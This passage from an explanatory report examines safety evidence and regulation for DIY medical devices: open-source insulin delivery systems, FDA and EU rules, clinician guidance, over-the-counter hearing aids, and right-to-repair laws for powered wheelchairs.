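The iLet stands out, but the share depends as much on a company's other reports as on its severe lows. Tandem and the iLet each have 29 reports with these words. If Tandem filed another 1,000 reports of high glucose, its share would drop from 1.9% to 1.2%, although its customers would be no safer from lows. The iLet has been on sale for a shorter time and probably has far fewer users, so its 29 reports could well mean a higher risk per person, but nobody can tell from MAUDE without the number of users.

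A word search also can't establish what happened. An ambulance may have come for an unrelated reason, and a report that a patient did not lose consciousness may contain the same words as a report that they did. Diabettech acknowledges that MAUDE can't show cause or frequency, and suggests reporting habits as one explanation. Its further breakdown by cause assigns 5.0% of the severe iLet reports to the algorithm alone. That can't be a share of the 29 reports in the table, because one report would be 3.4% and two would be 6.9%.

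The analysis is a good reason for Beta Bionics to publish the number of severe lows per year of use. But it is weak evidence that the iLet is many times more dangerous than a Tandem pump, and it supports no comparison with open-source systems.

### One public overdose against thousands of reports

Comparing the 2019 case with the 1,248 injuries in the Mobi recall doesn't show that home-built systems are safer, because Tandem has to report what it learns and the volunteers behind Loop and AndroidAPS don't. The FDA invites patients and doctors to report problems with unauthorized systems through its voluntary reporting programme, MedWatch. The developers asked users to do so in their 2019 statement, and the diabetes charity JDRF made the same appeal.

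A rough calculation shows how many cases could be missing from the record. At the rate Lum and colleagues confirmed among new Loop users, 10,000 people would have about 1,870 severe lows a year. Most would have happened with any treatment, but if Loop caused one in 51, the share attributed to it in that study, it would cause about 37 a year. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single attributed case, and established users may do better than beginners. Still, the overdose that led to an FDA warning is unlikely to be the only one.

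Injury counts for commercial devices can rise quickly for reasons other than new injuries. When Tandem wrote to t:connect users on March 26, 2024, it knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. Three weeks later the count was 224. Some of those injuries may have been new, but a letter to tens of thousands of customers can also lead them to connect earlier battery failures to the app. Open-source users get no such letter. Counts also depend on definitions. The t:slim speaker fault had 700 adverse events if a confirmed high glucose reading is enough to count, or 59 injuries if it isn't.

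User numbers are no more reliable. Patient Safety Learning gives 8,000 to 10,000 for the three main open-source systems, about a third of the British Columbia clinic's figure, so any injury rate would differ about threefold depending on which figure is used. Figures for commercial devices can also mislead. Becker's Hospital Review puts the number of affected Libre 3 sensors in the United States at about 3 million, but each lasts only about two weeks, so together they provide about 115,000 years of wear. All seven deaths happened in other countries, so dividing worldwide injuries by the number of American sensors would produce a meaningless rate.

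Even an accurate count of problems doesn't establish their cause. In the Brazilian survey, 4 of the 10 people who did not use AndroidAPS reported one or two episodes of ketoacidosis a year, so the high figure among users may not be due to the system. Ventura and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but ten non-users are too few to show one.

Device logs can change what an individual case is blamed on. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* describes an early trial of an overnight AID system in which two adults had severe lows during the weeks when they were using it. The logs showed that the system had lost its wireless link to the pump an hour before each episode, and had already suspended insulin because it predicted a low. One of the two had probably also taken extra insulin by mistake while changing an infusion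 set. Anyone who only counted the episodes would have blamed the dosing algorithm for both. One could still blame the system as a whole, since users have to live with dropped connections, but fixing the connection would be quite different from fixing the algorithm.

Some users also have reason not to report injuries. Wexler notes that professional groups have advised clinicians against recommending DIY diabetes systems. A patient may fear that a doctor who hears about an overdose will stop supporting the system, or that an insurer will stop paying for the pump. A parent who built a child's system has even more to fear. Others may worry that their report will lead to restrictions on a system they depend on. Nobody knows how many injuries go unreported for these reasons.

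### What would a usable record contain?

An investigator would have needed three things to locate the fault in the 2019 case: the values the converter sent, the values the dosing program received, and a finger-prick reading from about the same time. The converter was at fault if it sent 280 when the blood test showed 100, but if it sent 100 and the program recorded 280, the fault occurred after the converter. The program's version, any edits to its code, the user's settings and the pump's delivery history would show how the false reading led to an overdose and whether the limits worked.

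The devices already produce most of this information. AID programs log their readings and doses, and many users upload them to Nightscout. A reporting form could ask for the day's log, the version number and a description of what happened. The blood test is harder to get, because someone confused by low glucose may not do one, but an ambulance crew often will.

Calculating injury rates takes more than good case reports, because someone has to know how many people use each version of the system and for how long, ask all of them about injuries at regular intervals, and apply the same definition to every answer. Lum and colleagues did this for six months. A permanent study would have to be much larger and keep following people who stop using the system. It should also record faults that hurt nobody, such as a bolus button that stops working.

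Anna McCollister, a health technology consultant who sits on two FDA diabetes committees, told Consumer Reports that connected devices could support this kind of tracking in real time, but that Congress would have to pay for it. Volunteers are unlikely to manage it alone, because they would have to store intimate health data securely and find someone with medical training to judge the cases. Users would probably also want a promise that they would not lose their doctor or their supplies for filing a report.

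The reports must also reach people who can repair the software. MedWatch sends them to the FDA, which may have good reasons to protect a patient's identity but could still pass on the version number and an anonymous log. The OpenAPS developers had neither when they tried to find out what went wrong in 2019.

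## How have regulators and doctors responded?

Regulators have mostly left alone the people who build their own insulin systems. The FDA warned them in 2019, but it has put more visible effort into helping companies sell similar systems. Doctors and pharmacists have a harder choice, because a patient who uses an unapproved system still needs insulin, a pump and regular check-ups.

### The 2019 warning

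After learning of the overdose, the FDA told patients to use only devices it had reviewed and to ask their doctor which ones would suit them. It acknowledged that some people build their own systems because of cost, and suggested they talk to their doctor and insurer about coverage.

The FDA used the word "illegally" only for companies that market unauthorized devices and components. Its only comment about patients was that they "may choose to create these systems", and it didn't mention the volunteers who publish the code. It announced no action against users, volunteers or companies.

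This fits the FDA's main job of regulating the people who make and sell devices. But the advice is little use to someone whose insurer has already refused to pay. People who follow the build instructions have also seen blunter warnings from the developers. The notice probably mattered more to newcomers and to doctors, who might not have known that combining authorized parts can be dangerous.

### Medtronic recalls the pumps

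Six weeks later, Medtronic recalled the old pumps that had made home-built control possible. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explained that a stranger nearby could connect to one of these pumps by radio and make it give too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps. The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw.

Builders had relied on the same flaw for years, as Fierce Biotech noted in *Medtronic recalls DIY-favored insulin pumps, citing cybersecurity risks*. *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, an international consensus statement by Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021), traces the idea to a 2011 security conference, where somebody first showed that a MiniMed pump would accept remote commands. Its list of Medtronic pumps that work with open-source systems is almost the same as the recall list, including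 the software versions. For example, both lists include the 523 and 723 models only with version 2.4A or lower.

Medtronic (2019) told all owners not to connect third-party devices or use software it hadn't authorized. People with home-built systems could follow that advice only by turning the automation off. The company suggested switching to its own AID system, the MiniMed 670G, and offered some people an upgrade or a cheaper exchange.

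The recall is easy to defend, since nobody should wear a pump that a stranger can control. But it came eight years after the public demonstration, and complying meant that builders gave up a daily benefit to avoid an attack that nobody had recorded. A well-informed person could reasonably have kept the pump, and some probably did. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020) still lists the recall as open, and Medtronic wrote to customers again in January 2023. The same record lists 23,221 pumps of that one model, while the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) gives a total of about 4,000 affected US patients for all models. The larger figure presumably includes pumps that people had long since stopped using.

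The recall didn't stop people from building their own systems, because Loop had added support for the Omnipod two months earlier and AndroidAPS already worked with several other makes of pump. Braune and colleagues recommend that manufacturers let owners send commands securely to modern pumps that are still under warranty. That would keep strangers out while still giving owners access, much as Alber did when it told wheelchair users to peel off the stickers printed with their keys.

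### Approving the parts separately

The FDA at first treated an AID system as one high-risk device. A company that wanted to sell a dosing program needed a sensor and a pump to go with it, and any change of partner meant more regulatory work. Between 2018 and 2019 the agency created three categories that let companies bring the parts to market separately:

- An integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) sends readings to other devices and has to meet set standards of accuracy. The Dexcom G6 was the first, in March 2018.
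- An alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump accepts commands from a separate dosing program. Tandem's t:slim X2 was the first, in February 2019.
- An interoperable automated glycemic controller is the dosing program itself. Tandem's Control-IQ was the first, in December 2019, on the strength of a trial with 168 patients, as Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews.

The first product in a category must go through a longer review. Later ones can take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. According to Innolitics' *K234055*, the FDA also asks for clinical data on dosing programs from the intended users and a test of whether they can operate the programs safely.

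The categories allow companies to cooperate but don't require it. Braune and colleagues point out that no authority can force a pump maker to accept another company's program. Liability is one reason a pump maker might refuse. Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson (2019), in *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, explain that companies which build a closed system together almost always agree in advance who will pay if a patient sues. The maker of a pump that works with any approved program may be sued alongside a company it has no contract with. The three lawyers thought manufacturers could manage this risk, and warned that falling behind is also risky because a patient's lawyer can point to a competitor's safer design. Even so, by early 2023, every interoperable pump on the US market still worked only with its own maker's program.

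### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

In 2018, the nonprofit Tidepool set out to get a version of Loop through this system. Its founder, Howard Look, has a daughter with type 1 diabetes. Tidepool hired some of Loop's developers and used the Loop study as its clinical evidence. The FDA received the application on December 17, 2020 and cleared it on January 23, 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearance as the first by any regulator for an AID app built on a user-designed algorithm.

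The plans from the middle of 2019 show what Tidepool thought it had to change. DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, set them out for the FDA and the public:

| | Community Loop in 2019 | Tidepool's planned version |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user builds the app | The user downloads it and enters a prescription code |
| Settings | Users enter them when they find them in the app | The app asks for them before it connects to a pump, and limits or questions extreme values |
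| How long insulin acts | Users can choose a model that assumes as little as two hours | Tidepool removes that model |
| Carbohydrates | Loop also reads entries from food-tracking apps | The app uses only entries made in Loop |
| Retrospective correction | Users can turn it off | Always on |
| Changes to the code | Nine documented customizations | None |
| Problem reports | An issue report for the volunteers | A menu that also asks about injuries |

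Several of these changes remove real dangers. A program that assumes insulin stops working after two hours will ignore insulin that is still lowering glucose, and may give more. If Loop reads a meal from a diet app, it may give insulin for food the user has already taken insulin for or only planned to eat.

Tidepool also took two of the nine popular user customizations as evidence of what people wanted and built similar behavior into its version of Loop. One fills in the full recommended bolus on an Apple Watch, instead of the 75% that Loop had suggested. The other shortens the assumed absorption time for fast sugar from two hours to about 30 minutes.

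According to the copy of the clearance published by the consultancy Innolitics, the cleared app lets users set a target range between 87 and 180 mg/dL and warns them if they go outside 100 to 115. The lowest glucose level at which users can set the app to stop insulin is 67 mg/dL. People who download the finished app can't change these limits, so they are fixed, unlike the hard limits in AndroidAPS.

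These limits still leave plenty of room for error. For the person in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, lowering the target from 100 to 87 adds only a third of a unit to a correction. A wrong insulin sensitivity setting matters far more, but a general limit can catch only values that would be wrong for nearly everybody. A doctor therefore has to supply the first settings with the prescription.

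The evidence for the limits is indirect, because nobody in the Loop study used Tidepool's app. Tidepool picked out the 175 participants who were at least six years old, used one of two approved insulins, and had kept their settings within its planned limits at least 90% of the time. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%. But these people had chosen moderate settings for themselves. Someone who wants more aggressive dosing than the limits allow may try to get around them, for instance by entering carbohydrates they haven't eaten.

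Innolitics also reports 42.3 severe lows per 100 person-years for this group, more than twice the rate that Lum and colleagues confirmed in their whole cohort. That figure needs checking against the original, because the 23 episodes Innolitics lists for 175 people over six months come to about 26 per 100 person-years. Either way, the group is too small to show whether staying within the limits affects people's safety.

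### The same program in a pump

Tidepool Loop was still not on sale more than a year after it was cleared. Insulet and Medtronic had been Tidepool's development partners, but both had dropped out by the time of clearance, according to MedTech Dive, and no other pump was cleared to work with the app.

Tidepool Loop reached patients through DEKA, the engineering company behind the twiist pump. DEKA rewrote the program in another programming language and put it inside the pump. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA checked that the rewritten program behaved like the original. The company ran both through about a million simulated days with random inputs. They gave equivalent results on 99.76% of the days and differed on the other 2,400 or so. DEKA reviewed each of those days and attributed the discrepancies to tiny rounding differences that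 had pushed a value just over or under a threshold.

A volunteer project could not easily match that testing or the training that goes with it. Nurses and diabetes educators take a five-hour course before they may train patients, who then get about three hours of individual instruction. The pump works only with sensors that DEKA has validated. By July 2026, the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists, a US professional body, had included twiist in its comparison of commercial systems (ADCES, 2026).

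The FDA was still uncertain about how the program would perform in the wider population, and said it would order a study after the pump went on sale. The manufacturer now has duties to investigate complaints and report injuries. But twiist users have lost the freedom to change the code and choose the pump, which helped draw people to Loop. The pump is fixed even though the FDA had created its new categories so that people could mix devices. Downey and colleagues note that Tidepool's code is public and anyone may copy and change it. A person who does so is again using an unapproved system.

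Look expected both versions to last and told MedTech Dive that "there will always be a vibrant, thriving DIY community." That seems right as long as some people want features that no company has gotten cleared.

### A ceiling on hearing aids

The FDA went further with hearing aids, letting adults adjust their own. Its August 2022 rule, which took effect that October, lets adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss buy hearing aids without an exam, prescription or fitting and set them up with the manufacturer's app or test.

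The main safeguard is a limit on volume. An over-the-counter hearing aid may produce no more than 111 decibels, or 117 if it automatically turns down the amplification of loud sounds. The FDA first proposed limits of 115 and 120, then lowered both after consultation. The cut from 115 to 111 reduced the permitted sound energy by about 60%.

The 111-decibel output limit is for brief peaks. Under the workplace noise rule described earlier, a person would use up a day's exposure at that level in about 70 seconds. The limit protects the wearer from a slammed door much better than from months of listening to everything slightly too loud. The main American associations of hearing professionals had also asked for a 25-decibel limit on gain. The FDA decided against it, reasoning that the output limit gave enough protection and that a gain limit could make the aids less useful.

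To address the concern that people who buy hearing aids without an examination could miss a disease, the FDA requires a warning label. The box must list signs that call for a doctor, including sudden hearing loss and hearing that is worse in one ear. A label is a weaker safeguard than an examination because people can ignore it, but many buyers would otherwise have had neither a hearing aid nor an examination.

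In September 2024 the FDA authorized Apple software that turns AirPods Pro earphones into an over-the-counter hearing aid. The wearer takes a hearing test on an iPhone or iPad, the software sets the amplification from the result, and the wearer can then adjust volume, tone and balance. In a trial with 118 adults, those who set it up themselves reported about as much benefit as those with a professional fitting.

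A single limit on hearing aid output can work because the rule covers only adults with similar hearing loss, who rarely need more than 111 decibels. Insulin doses vary too much between people for a single limit to work.

The rule also does not help people who program their prescription aids with the professional fitting software. Their aids can be louder than the over-the-counter limit, and manufacturers may still refuse them the software. The rule does not cover people with severe hearing loss, who probably have the most to gain from repeated fine adjustment.

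### What UK and EU law makes of building your own

European device law mainly regulates supply. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, a device must meet the legal requirements before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, and both terms involve making it available to a user. Great Britain still uses rules based on the older EU directives, which work in much the same way, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

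On an ordinary reading of the law, a person who builds AndroidAPS for their own use has not supplied it to anyone else and needs no approval. The review for the German Diabetes Association reached a similar conclusion about criminal liability. Braune and colleagues add that European law explicitly permits people to work out how devices communicate with each other. They also found no court cases that settle who is responsible if such a system hurts somebody.

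One provision of the EU regulation puts a manufacturer's duties on any person who modifies a device already in use so that it may no longer comply, or who changes its intended purpose. Read literally, this could cover a wheelchair user who rewrites the firmware in their chair's controller. But duties such as registering the product and monitoring its safety after sale make little sense for someone who modifies only their own chair and sells nothing.

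Publishing code is harder to classify. The developers can argue that source code isn't ready for use until somebody compiles it, and that they are volunteers rather than a business. EU law covers devices supplied for free, but only if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity. But software can be a medical device in its own right, and the name AndroidAPS, short for Android artificial pancreas system, makes the program's medical purpose clear. The argument that users make the device themselves also gets weaker as building gets easier. If users only have to press buttons in a web browser, a court might see little difference between publishing the code and supplying the finished app.

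A business that supplies a finished app is clearly within the rules, even if it charges nothing. Downey and colleagues worked through how regulators would treat Tidepool Loop:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely risk class | II, the middle of three | III, the highest of four | IIb, the second highest of four |
| Can the maker rely on its similarity to an existing device? | Yes | Only with a contract giving access to the other maker's technical files | Yes, with evidence |
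| Does it need a clinical evaluation? | The FDA required clinical data for this type of controller | Yes | Yes |

The contract is a serious obstacle in the EU, because Tidepool would have to ask a competitor for its technical files. Downey and colleagues worry that such differences will discourage open-source developers from seeking approval at all. If so, the stricter EU rules could leave more people using software that no regulator has examined.

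Clinics that build apps for patients, as the one in British Columbia does, would face another set of rules in the EU. Hospitals there may make and use their own devices without the full approval process, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They must also document how they make the device and review experience from using it. This exemption might let a hospital build such apps legally, but it will be harder to qualify for as more commercial AID systems go on sale.

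### What clinicians are told to do

Most professional guidance now tells clinicians to keep treating people who use open-source AID. The 2021 consensus statement is the most detailed. Forty-four health professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries contributed, and Braune and colleagues set out what they think a careful clinician should do:

- discuss approved systems as well, and explain that the open-source ones are unregulated
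- keep prescribing pumps and sensors, even to patients who intend to use them in a home-built system
- help with settings, or refer the patient to someone who can
- write down what was discussed, including that the clinic takes no responsibility for the system
- report any injuries to the authorities.

They also support raising the subject with adults who might benefit, where local law allows, because they think withholding information about an effective treatment would be unethical. They do not recommend open-source systems over commercial ones for everyone.

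In its 2026 standards, the American Diabetes Association likewise tells clinicians to support and advise people who choose an open-source system. *Advanced Features of Open Source AID Apps for Diabetes Care*, which the diabetes educators' association (ADCES) offers its members, describes how Loop users set up temporary changes for exercise or illness and how AndroidAPS lets parents give a bolus remotely.

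Austrian specialists are somewhat more cautious. *Positionspapier* (Kietaibl, Schütz-Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2024), written for the Austrian Diabetes Association, advises clinicians not to recommend open-source systems over approved ones. Clinicians may prescribe the approved parts, but patients or their families should build and install the software themselves. The reasons are partly legal, but the group also thinks that people who build their own system get to know the technology and the community, and can deal with faults later.

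Their strongest argument for continued care is that a patient who meets with disapproval may stop coming to the clinic, and then nobody checks for damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. They also want every user to have a plan for pump failure, with insulin pens and enough supplies to go back to injections. They advise reviewing children's insulin needs every three or four months, because growth and puberty change the dose.

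### A prescription refused

A Canadian case illustrates the danger of refusing. Elezzabi (2025), in *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns*, describes a 23-year-old in Alberta who had waited four years for a publicly funded insulin pump. About a week after starting on the pump, the patient took an insulin prescription to a pharmacist they had known since childhood and mentioned that they planned to use a home-built system. Their endocrinologist supported the plan.

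The pharmacist refused to fill the prescription, citing liability, and asked for a new one to confirm that the prescriber approved. According to the patient, the pharmacist also put a note in their file and told their diabetes clinic. By the time the patient had seen their family doctor and got another prescription, the only insulin they had left was in the pump. They went back to the same pharmacy and got the insulin after saying they would not be using the system after all, and they no longer tell pharmacists about the system.

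Elezzabi heard only the patient's side, because contacting the pharmacist would have broken the patient's confidence. The pharmacist may have had reasons the patient didn't know. Checking with the prescriber was sensible, but the pharmacist could have done it by phone without delaying the insulin. The refusal put the patient at risk of ketoacidosis and didn't stop them using the system. The pharmacist also ended up knowing less than before, so the next pharmacist to dispense a drug that affects glucose or interferes with the sensor may not know to warn the patient.

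### Should doctors support, start or refuse?

The argument for refusing is about responsibility. A doctor who helps adjust an unapproved program may not understand it, can't call a manufacturer's helpline, and may have to explain the decision in court if the patient is hurt. Many doctors also have no time to learn a system that changes every few months. These are fair reasons to decline to advise on the software and refer the patient to a more experienced clinic.

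Concerns about liability are not good reasons to withhold insulin, supplies or ordinary care from patients who use DIY devices. Braune and colleagues point out that a device's approval doesn't rule out liability, and that a doctor who abandons a patient can also face a negligence claim. Ending a prescription for pump supplies doesn't make the patient safer, since they may go back to injections or buy second-hand equipment online.

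Written disclaimers give clinicians only limited protection. They can prove that a patient knew the system was unapproved, but they can't always excuse bad advice. In the UK, for example, a clinic can't use a form to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

Starting a patient on open-source AID is a bigger step than supporting one who has already chosen it, but the clinic in British Columbia shows why doctors might take it. Most users are well educated and confident with technology, so if doctors wait for patients to ask, the benefits go mainly to people who already have good care. A clinic that builds the app can offer it to families who would never have found the instructions, and can track which version each child is running.

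But the clinic then takes on work a manufacturer would normally do. It has to notice faults, send out updates and reach every family quickly when an iPhone update disables the bolus button. These patients also haven't built the system themselves, which the Austrian group wanted as a way to ensure that they could manage it when something breaks. By the consensus group's estimate, at least a fifth of users are children, who can't give the kind of consent that the argument from autonomy depends on.

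Whether a doctor should offer open-source AID depends largely on what else the patient can get. Where no commercial system is on sale, or none suits a very young child, a well-prepared clinic has a good case for offering it. Kietaibl and colleagues counted only two approved systems available in Austria in May 2024, neither of them tubeless. Where several approved systems are available and affordable, a doctor should normally start with one, because the glucose results are similar and a company must find and fix faults in its system. A patient who understands the difference and still prefers to build their own should be able to say so without losing their doctor.

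## What have right-to-repair disputes shown about safety?

A manufacturer that withholds parts, manuals and software makes its device harder to modify, but also harder to repair. In the United States, wheelchair users have made this a political issue, because a broken power chair can confine its owner to bed.

### What a broken wheelchair costs its user

The steering device on Destiny Maxam's wheelchair broke in 2023, and the supplier took almost five months to fix it. Her bed, unlike her chair, doesn't tilt to protect her lungs. She developed pneumonia while she waited and ended up on a ventilator, according to GBH News' *Mass wheelchair users wait months for simple repairs* (2026).

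In *Stranded*, Roberts (2022) surveyed wheelchair users to find out how common such waits are. Of 141 who answered, 62% put their average wait for a finished repair at four weeks or more, and 40% at seven weeks or more. Both figures seem to include three people whose supplier had never responded.

The US PIRG Education Fund, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for right-to-repair laws. It published the results during a campaign for one in Colorado, but the respondents lived in several states. Wheelchair users' groups passed the survey on to their members, and people with a bad experience were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also estimated their waits from memory. Experts who spoke to Connecticut Public (2022) put the average wait at two to four weeks, though they also knew of waits of six months or more.

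A wheelchair with a broken armrest still drives, so a long wait for a repair doesn't always leave the user stranded. But a 2016 study found that more than one in four repairs left the user stranded or made them miss work or a medical appointment, according to KFF Health News' *Despite a First-Ever ‘Right-to-Repair’ Law*.

Some of these repairs are easy. Bruce Goguen, who is paralyzed by multiple sclerosis, controls his wheelchair by pressing a button with his head. When the button wore out, his wife, Robin Bolduc, expected the supplier to take months to replace it, so she ordered several online for $20 each and plugged one in herself. In the PIRG survey, 61 of the 141 respondents thought a friend, relative or independent repairer could do more than half of their repairs, given the parts and information.

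Other repairs are harder. Harvard Health's *Millions rely on wheelchairs for mobility, but repair delays are hurting users* describes a study of 591 wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries, 64% of whom had needed a repair in the past six months. Among power-chair users who had needed only one repair, the most common problems were in the electrical system (29%) and the power and control system (27%). Repairers are most likely to need the manufacturer's software for these parts.

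Manufacturers' restrictions cause only some of the delay. Insurance rules also slow repairs, and giving owners access to parts doesn't change those rules. Suppliers often wait for an insurer's approval before they order a part, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, sometimes requires a doctor to confirm that the patient still needs the wheelchair. Medicare pays for parts and labor but not for the technician's travel, so suppliers tend to lose money on repairs and have little reason to hire more technicians.

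### Colorado's law and its successors

Colorado passed the first US right-to-repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. Since January 1, 2023, manufacturers have had to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, embedded software, firmware, tools and manuals. The law's current text, published by FindLaw, requires "fair and reasonable" terms and costs. If a repair disables an electronic security lock, the manufacturer must also supply whatever the repairer needs to reset it.

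A manufacturer need not supply a part it can no longer get itself. It may black out trade secrets in a manual, but only if the manual remains just as useful for repairs, and it can't withhold a whole manual or tool by calling it a trade secret. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Powered Wheelchairs* (2022), a breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, and contracts can't waive the duty. Manufacturers are not liable for other people's faulty repairs.

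Colorado later extended the law to farm equipment and consumer electronics, but powered wheelchairs are still the only medical devices it covers, so it doesn't apply to insulin pumps or hearing aids.

The law covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair, but the tools used for these can also modify a wheelchair. Roberts explains that a repairer may need the dealer's software to change the chair's speed damping when a motor is failing, or its grip settings when it gets new tires. An owner who gets that software for a repair could presumably also raise the chair's top speed, as with R-net's programming tool.

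Some owners do want to modify their wheelchairs. Arthur Torrey, a wheelchair user in Massachusetts, complained to Roberts about "super conservative" speed limits and a delay after each push of the joystick that felt like "driving with bungee cords". So manufacturers are right to expect that repair laws will lead to some modification. This supports limiting what repair tools can change, but it is a poor reason to leave people in bed waiting for a $20 button.

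Other states have followed, including California in 2024 and Washington in 2025. Connecticut's 2025 law inspired a Massachusetts bill that instead regulates the supplier's service. According to a June 2026 GBH News report, the bill would require suppliers to respond within one business day, finish repairs within ten, and lend the user a chair if the repair was going to take longer. Users could sue, and insurers could no longer require prior approval for repairs to chairs less than five years old. A supplier's representative objected to the duty to lend chairs.

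Access to parts most helps someone like Bolduc, who can do the work herself. A repair deadline does more for a user who lives alone and can't hold a screwdriver, and it doesn't give anyone new access to the chair's settings.

There seems to be no published study of whether waits in Colorado have shortened since 2023, or whether owners' repairs have injured anyone. The continuing delays in Massachusetts aren't evidence against Colorado's law, because Massachusetts has no such law for wheelchairs. To find out whether the law has helped, researchers could compare waits in Colorado before and after 2023 with those in a similar state. They would also have to ask owners about injuries, because owners aren't required to report a repair that goes wrong.

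### Why manufacturers object

Pride Mobility, which makes power wheelchairs, told KFF Health News that incorrect repairs could endanger patients. At an FDA workshop in 2016, AdvaMed, the main US trade association for device manufacturers, argued that independent repairers may lack training and proper test equipment, and may fit parts of unknown origin. Independent repairers also don't have to run a quality system or report injuries to the FDA, as manufacturers do. Imaging-equipment makers added that accident investigators may be unable to find out who last worked on a machine.

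Security is also an argument against giving repairers more access, because they often need access that an attacker would want too, and a password known to thousands of repair shops is hard to keep secret. But restricting access can be worse for security if it leaves devices without updates, because repairers also install security patches. FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) found that many manufacturers, hospitals and independent repairers lacked the expertise to keep devices secure during servicing.

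All of this is plausible, but finding out whether independent repair hurts more people requires looking at injuries. Congress ordered the FDA to look into the question.

### Forty deaths, and one bad repair

The FDA's 2018 report drew on these searches, one of them by ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety:

| Search | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE reports that mention a repair by an independent firm | March 1992 to June 2017 | 4,301 reports, including 40 deaths, 294 serious injuries and 3,791 malfunctions |
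| ECRI's search of MAUDE for servicing errors on reusable equipment | 2006 to 2015 | 86 of about 2.1 million reports |
| Complaints to the FDA about servicing or remanufacturing | From 2009 | 68 complaints, one of which reported injuries, to two patients |

The FDA's count of forty deaths included any report that mentioned an independent repair, whether or not the repair had caused the harm. The agency could firmly link only three of the deaths to servicing. In two cases, engineers died while working on scanners. The third death happened after a rail for a patient lift was refitted incorrectly, and it is the only one of the three in which a bad repair appears to have killed a patient.

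The FDA concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether servicing was a widespread danger, and that new rules were not justified. It also found that many manufacturers and independent firms service devices well.

In AdvaMed's *Comments on FDA Report on Quality, Safety, Effectiveness of Servicing Medical Devices* (2018), the manufacturers replied that the FDA would have the evidence if it made independent repairers register and report injuries. They have a point. The FDA estimated that 16,520 to 20,830 US firms service medical devices, so 4,301 reports in 25 years is about one for every four or five firms. The number is probably so low more because of gaps in reporting than because servicing is safe.

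But the FDA doubted that mandatory reports would answer the question, because people often don't realize that a repair caused a failure, and reports don't show how many repairs went well. It wanted error rates by device and type of repairer. Its own search couldn't provide them because it left out repairs by manufacturers and hospitals, so the FDA had nothing to compare the independent firms with.

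The missing data don't support the manufacturers' case either. Manufacturers filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, and they compete with independent firms for repair work, so they have the information and a motive to show that their competitors are dangerous. If independent repair often killed patients, manufacturers would probably have been able to document more than one clear case. This is moderately good evidence about professional repair firms, which mostly work for hospitals, but much weaker evidence about people who repair their own wheelchairs, because manufacturers may never hear about their mistakes.

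The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, reached a stronger conclusion in *Nixing the Fix*, its May 2021 report to Congress, which found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for restricting repair. Manufacturers had warned, for example, that an untrained person could puncture a lithium battery and start a fire. The FTC accepted that this danger was real but said manufacturers had not shown that independent repairers were less careful than authorized ones. It also found no evidence that independent shops were more likely to misuse customers' data.

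The FTC was right to ask the companies for evidence, since they were the ones restricting their customers. But its report was mainly about phones and cars. A botched phone repair usually results in a broken phone, while a badly repaired pump can give the wrong dose for days before anyone notices. The report shows that manufacturers had not proved their restrictions were justified, but it doesn't establish how risky it is to repair a medical device.

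### A stiffer door and a faster motor

The FDA also concluded that most of the comments, complaints and injury reports blaming bad servicing for harm were actually about remanufacturing, which it defines as any work that significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. For example, one patient died when the camera fell from an imaging system remanufactured without FDA clearance. The FDA's claim about most reports is hard to check, because only 28 of the 68 complaints concerned remanufacturing.

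FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) gives guidance on which repairs count as remanufacturing. In one example, the door of an infusion pump has bent and pinches the tubing, so the pump no longer delivers fluid at the right rate. A repairer fits another company's door, which has the same dimensions but is stiffer. The repairer measures the hinges and latch, checks that the pump's flow is accurate again, and finds no new risk. Under the guidance, this repair is not remanufacturing, even though the part is not the manufacturer's own.

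In another example, a power wheelchair's motor fails and the repairer can't find one with similar specifications, so they fit a motor of the same size with a different power and top speed. The chair can now go faster than its maker intended, and its controller and software may not work properly with the new motor. The FDA counts this as remanufacturing.

The test is how the finished device performs, so it doesn't matter that the person who fitted the motor was only trying to get the chair moving again. The FDA can also treat an improvement to a device as remanufacturing.

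The wheelchair example also supports the campaigners' argument. If the manufacturer had supplied the right motor, the job would have been an ordinary repair. The FDA warns that people can accidentally remanufacture a device when they lack the instructions for restoring it, and encourages manufacturers to publish specifications, maintenance schedules and test procedures. Withholding this information can make a device less safe, because some owners will attempt the repair anyway and have no way to check the result.

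The FDA is stricter about software. Reinstalling the manufacturer's program, restoring an earlier configuration and reading fault codes are unlikely to count as remanufacturing. Most other software changes probably do, unless the manufacturer has authorized them. The FDA says nobody can calculate the probability of a software failure by the usual statistical methods, so it doesn't recommend judging software changes by the kind of risk assessment that works for a pump door. Replacing a pump's dosing program with an open-source one would almost certainly count as remanufacturing.

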